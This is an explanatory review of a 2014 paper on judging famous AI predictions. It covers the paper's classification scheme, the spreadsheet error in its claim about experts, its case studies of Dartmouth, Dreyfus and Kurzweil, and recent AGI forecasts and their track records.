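# "The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" (2014): its methods, its five case studies and how they have held up

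## What the paper set out to do and how it classifies predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a paper about how to judge predictions of artificial intelligence. People have made such predictions since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would pass for human in about 30% of short written conversations, a challenge now called the Turing test. Later predictions of when human-level AI would arrive ranged from very soon to never. Human-level AI here means a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a person's, now more commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

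Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions by kind, propose ways of testing them, and try the tests on five famous cases. They wanted to build tools that would also work on predictions not yet settled. The cases are the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name; the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research; the philosopher John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" argument; the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*; and Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on "AI drives", behaviours such as self-protection that he expected from AIs with almost any goal.

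### Where the paper came from

Armstrong was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The moderator who introduced his 2012 talk *How We're Predicting AI* said he had a background in advanced mathematics and computational biochemistry. Sotala worked on the paper as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, according to the institute's announcement, *New Paper*. Armstrong seems to have done most of the writing. In the forum thread where he announced publication, a co-author, evidently Sotala, replied that his own name was on the paper mainly because it drew on predictions he had helped to classify.

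Those predictions came from an earlier project. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of published predictions to study timelines, meaning predictions that give a date for human-level AI or another milestone. They called that paper the first in a project and left the other kinds of prediction for later. The 2014 paper applied their classification, almost unchanged, to those other kinds.

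The paper came out of a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI, held at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012, which Ó hÉigeartaigh helped run by handling the practical side. Müller (2014) reports in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, the editorial to the resulting special issue, that 11 of the 39 submissions were accepted. Omohundro, one of the five predictors the paper assesses, gave a keynote at the conference and also appears in the special issue. Müller also explains why such an assessment was somewhat urgent. He and a colleague had polled technical experts, who estimated a better than even chance that machines would surpass people in nearly all respects by 2050. He refers readers to Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh on whether such estimates should be trusted.

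In March 2013 Armstrong posted the five case studies, one at a time, on the online forum LessWrong. He explained in *AI prediction case study 1* (Armstrong, 2013) that deadlines had kept him from asking for comments before submitting. The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* received Armstrong and colleagues' paper on 28 March, accepted it on 25 April 2013, and put it online on 25 April 2014, in volume 26, issue 3. The paper's statements about what machines cannot yet do therefore mostly describe the machines of early 2013.

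### What counts as a prediction

Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, even if it has no date, because all such statements constrain what a believer expects to happen. The law of conservation of energy has no date, for example, but anyone who accepts it expects every perpetual motion machine to fail. Arguments that AI is impossible and warnings about how AI systems will behave therefore count as predictions too. The falsifiability requirement resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view that some observation must be able to show a scientific claim to be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala had already given a practical reason for it in 2012, which was that people with opposite opinions can eventually come to agree about a claim that events could refute.

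The paper divides predictions into four types. Timelines and outcome predictions, such as Turing's, give the date of a milestone. Scenarios are conditional predictions. Robin Hanson, for instance, argued in 1994 that if human-level AIs were inexpensive to run and their owners could copy them at will, they would put ordinary people out of work on a massive scale. Plans are conditional predictions that a particular course of action will achieve a particular goal. The paper's example is a proposed route to AI in which engineers would scan somebody's brain and then run a simulation of it. The fourth type, "issues and metastatements", covers obstacles to AI and claims about the whole field. It includes David Deutsch's claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

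The classification is useful because it shows when a prediction can be tested. A timeline can be tested when its date arrives, Hanson's scenario once somebody builds the cheap, copyable machine, and a plan once somebody tries it. Plans don't fit the definition well, because no number of failed attempts would refute the claim that brain scanning can lead to AI, although one success would confirm it. A few pages later, Armstrong and colleagues write "falsifiable/verifiable" instead, a looser phrase that suits their examples better.

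### How predictors reach their conclusions

The classification also divides predictions by method into six types. A causal model derives an outcome from the factors that produce it, as physics does with momentum and energy. Outside the hard sciences, people seldom know the causes well enough for that, so many use a non-causal model, which extends a trend without explaining its causes. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The outside view predicts a case by grouping it with others that supposedly follow the same pattern. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that it improves accuracy in some domains, but warn that predictors often use it without saying so and rarely justify the grouping.

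Philosophical arguments range from flat declarations that AI is impossible to careful accounts of problems that its builders would have to solve. The remaining category is judgement, which can be expert or non-expert. Few arguments about AI are logically complete, and expert judgement is the trained opinion a specialist uses to fill the gaps. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala called this "expert authority" and tied it to the predictor's status. The later wording is fairer, because it links the expert's contribution to particular gaps in an argument, which a reader can find. Non-expert judgement includes that of eminent people outside their own field, such as a celebrated physicist, who on this view will generally do no better on AI than anyone else.

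Most real predictions mix these methods. Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos" takes the outside view by grouping biological evolution, technology and computing into one category. It then builds a causal model to predict the time to the "Singularity", his term for a coming transformation driven by machine intelligence. Moore's law, a non-causal trend, is a key input, but the prediction rests mainly on Kurzweil's own expertise. The paper also gives a simpler example, in which an expert says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power and uses Moore's law to find the year. Although the date comes from a trend, the prediction depends on the expert being right that this much power is enough.

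The labels that Armstrong and colleagues attach to their five cases are these:

| Case | Type | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | Plan | Expert judgement, outside view |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Issues and metastatements | Outside view, non-expert judgement, philosophical arguments |
| Searle, 1980 | Issues and metastatements; scenario | Philosophical arguments, expert judgement |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Timelines and scenarios | Expert judgement, causal models, non-causal models, indirect philosophical arguments |
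| Omohundro, 2008 | Issues and metastatements | Philosophical arguments, expert judgement |

Only Kurzweil's book is classed as a timeline prediction, so a definition that required a date would have excluded most of the cases. The labels are less precise than the analysis. For example, the paper finds an outside view in both Kurzweil's and Omohundro's predictions, but neither label includes it. In his forum version, Armstrong made a larger error by calling expert judgement a common feature of all the cases, although the paper classes Dreyfus as a non-expert. The later text omits that sentence.

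### Four tests and one precaution

The paper offers four ways to test a prediction once its type and methods are known. The first is to restate it as a falsifiable claim, even if that means looking to the intuitions behind a philosophical argument. The second is to expose its unstated assumptions, where the real disagreement often lies. For trend models, the paper adds its own check, "counterfactual resiliency", which means considering whether the trend would have held if history had gone slightly differently. The third is to put empirical evidence before opinion wherever any exists, including the record of the predictor's nearer-term forecasts. The fourth, for predictions that still depend on an expert, is to assess whether experts tend to do well at that kind of task and whether this one has a good record of clear predictions.

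Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, threatens this analysis when a prediction is old. Critics come to think that people at the time should have known better, and predictors unconsciously edit their memories until they recall having been right. Armstrong and colleagues therefore try to weigh each text against the knowledge available when it was written, and they ignore later justifications and clarifications. This rule can penalise an author who wrote carelessly and later explained what he had meant. It also cannot correct for the choice of cases. Dreyfus's paper, for instance, is famous partly because of how things turned out.

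### A forecast from 2026

In September 2026 Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, stood by his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of *Financial Times* reporting. This is a timeline prediction, so its value depends on how the milestone is defined, and arguing over the date will settle little while people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Legg replied that it was unclear whether Astra met even OpenAI's own standard, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

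The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would also be capable of feats such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years later. His proposed test is a broad suite of ordinary human tasks, after which teams with complete access to the system spend months looking for weak points. If they find none, the system qualifies. This makes the claim testable, though someone must still decide which tasks are typical, and a system finished late in 2028 would not have a result until 2029.

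The probability is harder to test, because neither outcome refutes a 50% chance. Legg joked about this in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, imagining the people who would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. His older forecast is easier to test. In the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his estimates. His 90% confidence range was 2018 to 2036, which will have missed if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2036.

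In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg explains how he reached his prediction. He formed the view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. This is a non-causal model. Legg adds a causal one, in which more computing power and data make scalable algorithms more valuable, which attracts investment, which improves all three. His date comes from a further step. He expected that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and he thought this would eventually unlock AGI. A reader can look up the growth curves and examine each link in the feedback argument, but the last step is expert judgement, as it was for the paper's imaginary expert with Moore's law.

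That step involves examining the expert. When Carl Shulman commented on the 2009 post that other people with strong credentials disagreed, naming the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, Legg answered that cognitive science was unlikely to help much in building AGI. He may have been right, but Armstrong and colleagues hold that only objective criteria can settle a dispute about which field counts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. These recent track records give limited help in judging Legg because he belongs to both groups.

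In 2023 the quantity of training data was central to Legg's explanation, but his 2009 post doesn't mention its growth. In the 2009 post, he argued from the speed of supercomputers and from what neuroscientists were learning about the brain. Legg may well have held the view about data in 2001, as he recalls, but under the paper's rule about original wording, the 2009 forecast gets credit only for the reasons in the 2009 text. The date has also moved slightly. Patel quotes a 2011 version in which Legg described his estimate as a log-normal curve, with a long tail of later years, a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028. The halfway point of such a curve falls around 2027, so a 50% chance by 2028 is a later forecast than the one he began with, even though 2028 appears in both.

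## Judging predictions by the predictor's expertise: the timeline database, Dartmouth and Dreyfus

Legg's date depends in the end on his own judgement, as do most dated predictions of human-level AI. To find out what such judgement is worth, Armstrong and colleagues turned to psychological research on experts, which suggests that accuracy depends mostly on the task. They reproduce a table from 1992 in which the psychologist James Shanteau listed the features of tasks that experts do well and badly. Paraphrased, its ten contrasts are these:

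| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they assess stays the same | what they assess keeps changing |
| they are judging things | they are judging behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is hard to predict |
| people expect some mistakes | people expect almost none |
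| the task comes up again and again | the task is a one-off |
| they get feedback | they get no feedback |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective impressions |
| the problem splits into parts | the problem can't be split |
| they usually have tools to help them decide | they seldom have such tools |

For AI the important row is feedback. Experts perform best when they soon learn whether they were right, and much worse when they learn late or never. Someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years may wait that long to find out, and then learns the result of only one prediction. Armstrong and colleagues find only one row clearly in the predictors' favour, which is that people in this field expect errors. Some rows are hard to apply. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), for example, wondered in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* whether a prediction about human-level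 AI concerns a thing or a behaviour.

Experts can make better predictions by breaking the problem into parts. The paper also cites evidence that they often do better if they put their criteria into a simple model and use its prediction. Disagreement among experts is harder to deal with. Armstrong and Sotala reason that if large groups with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the conclusions can't come from the training. That goes too far, because one group may have learned more from it, but an outsider can't easily tell which group that is.

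Forecasters now get some of the feedback on short-range predictions that they lacked in 2013. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people's forecasts of AI progress by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast for the best score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected 62%, and the best model reached 82%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Half of them thought that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2030. This half predicted 2025 about as well as the rest, so accuracy over short periods doesn't yet show whose long-range forecasts to believe.

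### Grind and insight

Armstrong and colleagues add their own distinction between goals that need only "grind", meaning hard work and resources that will reliably get there, and goals that need "insight", meaning new and unexpected ideas. People can predict grind fairly well. Managers who aren't directly involved in a project are often good at estimating how long it will take, and Moore's law averages the grind of many engineers into a steady curve. Most predictions based on Moore's law assume that AI needs only grind. Armstrong and colleagues accept such a prediction only if the predictor makes a good case for that assumption, and they name the plan to simulate a scanned brain as one of the few for which this has been done.

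The paper's example of a problem that requires insight is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture (dated 1885 in the paper) about how the prime numbers are distributed. It is hard to see how anyone could predict when mathematicians will prove it. If building an AI also requires insight of this kind, timeline predictions need much larger error bars.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day a joint statement, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. Hardly anyone had predicted the date. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was about 2035, down from the 2040s in July, as Mowshowitz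 (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Some of the individual forecasts had not been updated recently, so forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than that, though nowhere near 2026.

Recent evidence hadn't helped much either. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. Häggström mentions these in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) and still calls Alpöge's announcement a huge surprise. This is only one case, but it fits the paper's claim that insight is hard to date. The error was also on the side of caution. In 2012, when the problem had been open for 153 years, Armstrong and Sotala took its age as a hint that a solution wasn't close, and it lasted another 14 years.

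The proof also blurs the distinction between insight and grind. In the account Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge chose the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler setting, then Claude supplied many of the decisive steps and "far outpaced" him near the end. If models can produce new ideas, developers can to some extent get insight by using more computing power, which looks more like grind. One proof guided by an expert mathematician isn't enough to establish how far this goes.

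### The 95 dated predictions

Shanteau's table suggests that timeline predictions will be poor. To test this, Armstrong and Sotala used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It held 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single "median" year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's year in a collection of expert opinions. If a prediction was only for partial AI, or was for superintelligence, he left the date unchanged. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, points out that this method can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the people who say them probably mean much the same.

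The predictions disagreed widely. Excluding the few dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) was 26 years for "experts" and 27 for "non-experts". Over a third of all predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years in the future, and the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. A cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but too distant for anyone to refute the prediction during the predictor's current career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected lifespan.

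Two groups of predictions can be equally spread around different averages, so equal spreads don't show that experts and non-experts predicted the same dates. In the 2012 paper's more direct comparison, 21 of the 62 "expert" predictions (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to timeline predictions.

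### The misread column

That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts described in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). The published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Eight columns recorded how people had reached their predictions, and one was labelled "expert authority". It applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the 2012 paper. Sotala suggested that this column must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and both he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was based on an error.

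"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave an opinion without reasons, along with non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An expert who offered a model or an argument was therefore counted as a "non-expert". Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appear in both groups, so the analysis partly compared them with themselves. These repeats make up only a little over a tenth of the data, but other entries also look misplaced. For example, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were counted as non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Still, Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously wrong about expertise, and another 30 that were doubtful for other reasons. The label matched expertise to some degree, but too loosely to support the conclusion.

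The 2014 paper was published two years before the correction and repeats the claim in its introduction and results. The claim should carry no weight. Even with correct labels, comparing predicted dates can show whether two groups agree, but not which is more accurate.

For the correction, Armstrong regrouped the predictions by what the predictors actually did. AGI researchers here are those who work specifically on general intelligence.

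| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but he warned that the data were very sparse. The preference is plain for AGI researchers and futurists and much weaker for AI researchers. The groups also clearly differ, contrary to the original finding. AI Impacts found a similar gap after removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

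This gap doesn't show that AGI researchers know more. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it, and people who volunteer a prediction in public may do so because they have something exciting to say. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar groups gave dates roughly a decade later than these public predictions. The predictions still disagree widely after the correction, because that disagreement doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. The argument from Shanteau's table also still stands, but the data no longer seem to confirm it for experts in particular.

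### How experts have done on resolved questions

A better way to compare experts with others is to score forecasts whose outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* does this for a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

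Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four AI questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. In Todd's more recent scoring, too, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Expertise therefore does seem to help in predicting near-term AI progress, although the experts' forecasts were still poor.

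Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. This only partly supports the paper's preference for models over judgement, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The experts' better record on AI is therefore of limited help in judging predicted dates that are decades away.

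### The Dartmouth proposal

Few predictors have looked more qualified than the four men who proposed the Dartmouth project in 1955. John McCarthy was a mathematician interested in the nature of thought, and Marvin Minsky had worked extensively with neural networks. Nathaniel Rochester had designed the IBM 701, the first mass-produced general-purpose computer, and Claude Shannon had founded information theory. Unlike most people who predict AI, they had direct feedback on what computers could do.

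The Dartmouth organisers' plan also looked sound. They split the problem into parts, cited earlier successes, and acknowledged difficulties such as the inefficiency of searching through every possibility. Armstrong and colleagues see an implicit outside view behind the plan, in that the organisers were used to solving hard problems by building simple models and improving them, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Computers already did calculations that only very skilled people could manage, and nobody had much reason to suspect that parsing English would be harder for them.

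There were grounds for doubting the Dartmouth proposal even then. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is, and formal models might have succeeded early because they handled the easiest cases. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so expecting intelligence from such a machine meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Even so, Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its time and lacked only some humility. But they call its predictions "very wrong", because all the tasks proved much harder than the organisers had claimed and remained unfinished.

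The proposal's wording doesn't support such a harsh verdict. Its central conjecture, that a machine can "in principle" simulate every feature of intelligence, has no date. The organisers wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. For the summer they predicted only "a significant advance" on "one or more of these problems", so a single advance would have been enough. To show that this prediction failed, Armstrong and colleagues would have had to say what counts as significant and look at what the group achieved in the summer of 1956. They do neither, although their own first test is to restate a prediction so that evidence can refute it.

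The remark that nobody had completed these tasks "even today" is also out of date. Machines now converse in ordinary language, and the Riemann hypothesis was about as good an example as any of a problem reserved for people. But the organisers expected to succeed by describing intelligence precisely. Nobody has written such a description, and today's models learn from data instead. The paper's main lesson from Dartmouth therefore still looks right. The group understood certain concepts informally, captured part of that understanding in formal models, and assumed they could capture the rest the same way.

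### Dreyfus's "Alchemy and AI"

Dreyfus wrote "Alchemy and AI" in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It compared AI research to alchemy and described a recurring cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. From this outside view, Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that decent chess computers were still a long way off. He also saw that programs of the time would struggle with the ambiguity of human language, which people resolve from context, and with recognising objects, which people do through processes they aren't aware of. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with being right for the right reasons.

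Dreyfus pushed his conclusions too far. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers, that no direct progress towards intelligent machines was then possible, and that in the long run people would have to think about "non-digital automata". By the time of the 2014 paper, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which depends heavily on ambiguous language. Dreyfus hadn't foreseen that researchers would find new methods for the problems he described. He later said he had never claimed AI was impossible, but that later statement doesn't count under the paper's rule about original wording.

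A sensible reader in 1965 could still have dismissed Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, flatly contradicted people who did, and relied mainly on his own judgement. Outside logic, philosophy had contributed little to the field. But he knew the research well, and many of his claims were testable. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reading a non-expert's prediction as if someone else had written it, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and checking that one's opinion stays the same. This would have helped with Dreyfus, whose insults gave AI researchers an extra reason to ignore him. Without accepting his conclusions, they could have admitted that he might be right about some things and watched whether the cycle continued.

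### Experts wrong, outsider right?

According to the paper, the Dartmouth group should by all reasonable measures have been much more reliable than Dreyfus, yet "reality was completely opposite". How well this contrast holds up depends partly on the year in which the predictions are graded.

Some of the grades are permanent. Dreyfus was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and the outcome of the Dartmouth summer won't change. Grades for undated claims can change, and later grading favours the optimist. The claim that a machine can use language may be proved right but never wrong, because the machine could always come later, while the claim that digital computers will never manage it can only be proved wrong. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could still count language among the unfinished tasks. Dreyfus was the better guide to the decades after 1965, but in 2026 the Dartmouth conjecture,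 though still unproved for every aspect of intelligence, looks much better than his claim that digital computers were near their limit.

People remember Dreyfus but have forgotten most of the outsiders who were wrong, so his success shows that an outsider can beat the experts, but not how often this happens. Armstrong and colleagues say that outsiders' predictions are "most often in error", and refer to their discussion of non-expert judgement, which gives reasons not to trust non-experts but contains no count of their errors.

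To find the rate, someone would have to collect outsiders' predictions, famous or not, and score them all, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its participants. The timeline database can't be used for this. After AI Impacts cleaned it, only six of the predictions made since 2000 came from people who were neither researchers nor futurists, and their median predicted date was 2101.

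## Testing trend models and track records: Kurzweil's forecasts

Experts and outsiders can both extend a trend instead of relying on judgement alone. But a non-causal model like this is hard to criticise because it includes no causes to check. Armstrong and colleagues devised their counterfactual resiliency test for such models and applied it to Moore's law, the economist Robin Hanson's model of past growth, and Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns". Kurzweil also has a track record to check, because he made many predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book.

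### Changing history to test a trend

Armstrong explains the steps more fully in a 2012 forum post, *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*. The tester writes down the trend that goes into the model, the prediction that comes out, and the real outcome, then imagines a different but plausible history. If that history changes the trend but not the outcome, or the reverse, the model is probably missing something.

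Armstrong gives the toy example of someone who claims that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther's theses of 1517, whatever else happened. If a huge asteroid had landed in the English Channel in the meantime, this model would still predict Western dominance, even though it would no longer follow. If a similar monk had protested in 1217 and the Church had burnt him, the model would predict dominance by 1617, although European history would probably have gone on much as before. The claimant may answer that he obviously meant to exclude asteroids, and that Luther mattered only because Europe had printing presses and literate readers. Such answers are useful because they add missing assumptions to the model, which people can then debate.

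Hanson sets out his model in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). The human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years under farming. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years. Each transition made growth between 60 and 250 times as fast. Hanson writes that after another such transition the economy would double in a week to a month, though dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. He thinks the most likely cause is machines that replace human labour, probably simulated brains. He is less precise about when this will happen. The hunting era lasted nine doublings and the farming era seven, while industry has already had ten, so the next transition looks overdue. A comparison with the earlier growth of animal brains, which took 16 doublings,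 points to about 2075.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that this pattern could easily have been different. A different climate could have kept people hunting for much longer, and Europe might have industrialised later without its large coal reserves. In his post, Armstrong also gives an example in which the pattern stays the same but the outcome changes in a way nobody could have foreseen from Hanson's growth rates. If people had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and slice for scanning, and engineers might have simulated them by the 1960s or 1970s.

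Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns puts the evolution of life, the progress of technology and the growth of computing on one accelerating curve. But a meteor impact or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and a second, deadlier Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. The law implies that such events could not have disrupted the curve, so anyone who accepts it must reject a good deal of established science and history. Kurzweil is neither a biologist nor a cosmologist, and Armstrong and colleagues found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who agreed with him. They call the law "almost certainly in error" and suggest treating it as a literary device.

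Moore's law is much harder to break. Armstrong imagines that Intel went bankrupt early, that silicon was scarce, or that nobody discovered photolithography, a technique for making chips. None of these would clearly have stopped the doubling, which has already survived large changes in technology and in what people use computers for. His best candidate is a political change. The trend may depend on a market economy, since some evidence suggests that communist states had no Moore's law of their own. Kurzweil's law holds up equally well if limited to computing, and Armstrong and colleagues accept it in that form.

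### What the test can show

Readers of Armstrong's post asked who decides whether an alternative history is plausible. Armstrong had suggested that the ancient Greeks might have had an industrial revolution, but some readers answered that they couldn't have, because steam engines needed cheap coal and iron good enough to hold pressure. One reader added that even if they had, the gap between farming and industry would have been about 10,000 years instead of 12,000, which might move Hanson's estimate by only a decade. Another pointed out that farming arose independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after a couple of million years of hunting. That would make its timing look less accidental than the test assumes, although the end of the last ice age may explain why it arose in so many places at about the same time.

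Armstrong also faced the objection that he had tested the other models, but not Moore's law, against asteroid impacts. He replied that disasters were a fair test of Kurzweil's model because its curve already runs through a history full of them. Moore's law covers only a few decades, and the real economic crises of that period hadn't disturbed it. Another objection was that chipmakers use Moore's law as a road map and may keep the trend going by aiming at it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the industry could then have set a target of doubling every month and met it.

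The test is therefore better at exposing assumptions than at refuting models, because it compares a model with somebody's beliefs about history, and either could be wrong. It also favours trends whose causes are poorly understood. Armstrong and colleagues say that Moore's law is hard to break partly because nobody agrees on why it works, but a trend with unknown causes may be fragile in ways that nobody has thought of. A trend that would have held under a different history can also still run into physical limits in the future. One reader of the 2012 post noted that chip clock speeds had already levelled off by then, while transistors were still getting denser.

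### Grading the predictions

A track record avoids most of these arguments about imaginary histories. Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for graders on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people volunteered and nine took part. Each grader received the statements in a different random order and graded as many as they wished on a five-point scale, according to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013). Predictions that came true by 2011 still counted, because Kurzweil seemed to have forced many of them into a ten-year format. Graders were asked to give no benefit of the doubt to ambiguous wording and to consider whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the prediction, but not to mark it down for being obvious.

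The nine volunteers made 531 assessments, about three per statement. One of them, Olivia Schaefer, assessed all 172 statements, but giving each volunteer equal weight changes the results by only about a percentage point.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 graders. Twenty-four of the graders assessed every statement, so the 3,078 assessments have far fewer gaps than in the first exercise.

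| Grade | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 (27%) | 12% |
| Weakly true | 82 (15%) | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 58 (11%) | 10% |
| Weakly false | 73 (14%) | 15% |
| False | 172 (32%) | 50% |

About 43% of the assessments for 2009 were favourable (the paper's 42% comes from adding rounded figures), compared with 24% for 2019. The graders agreed perfectly on five of the 2019 statements, rating them all "false". All five concerned realistic virtual contact, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images. The best-scoring statement was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

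Volunteers on Youtopia, a site where people collected points for good works, graded the 2009 predictions separately. Armstrong reports in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) that 30% of their grades were true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. The paper gives these grades less weight because the volunteers chose their own statements and the grading wasn't blind. Armstrong had told the nine volunteers to judge each statement apart from its neighbours, but the Youtopia instructions left this out.

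### Why the scores differ so much

Kurzweil graded himself far higher. Early in 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and called 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102 of 108, or 94%. In his longer review that October, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he gave himself 127 of 147, or 86%.

Part of the gap comes from deciding what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote of 2009, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel," and added, "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." Intelligent roads didn't arrive, and local roads stayed conventional. Armstrong's list treats these as two statements, so Kurzweil scores 50%. Someone who agrees on the facts but reads them as a single prediction would give him 0%. Splitting can also hurt a predictor, because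 four statements that all depend on a technology that never appears count as four errors instead of one.

Differences in counting can't explain most of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment and the volunteers', however. Kurzweil conceded that six of his 108 predictions were less than essentially correct. The nine volunteers gave unfavourable grades 46% of the time, which corresponds to about 79 of the 172 statements. For counting alone to explain the gap, those six predictions would have to contain about 13 false statements each, on average.

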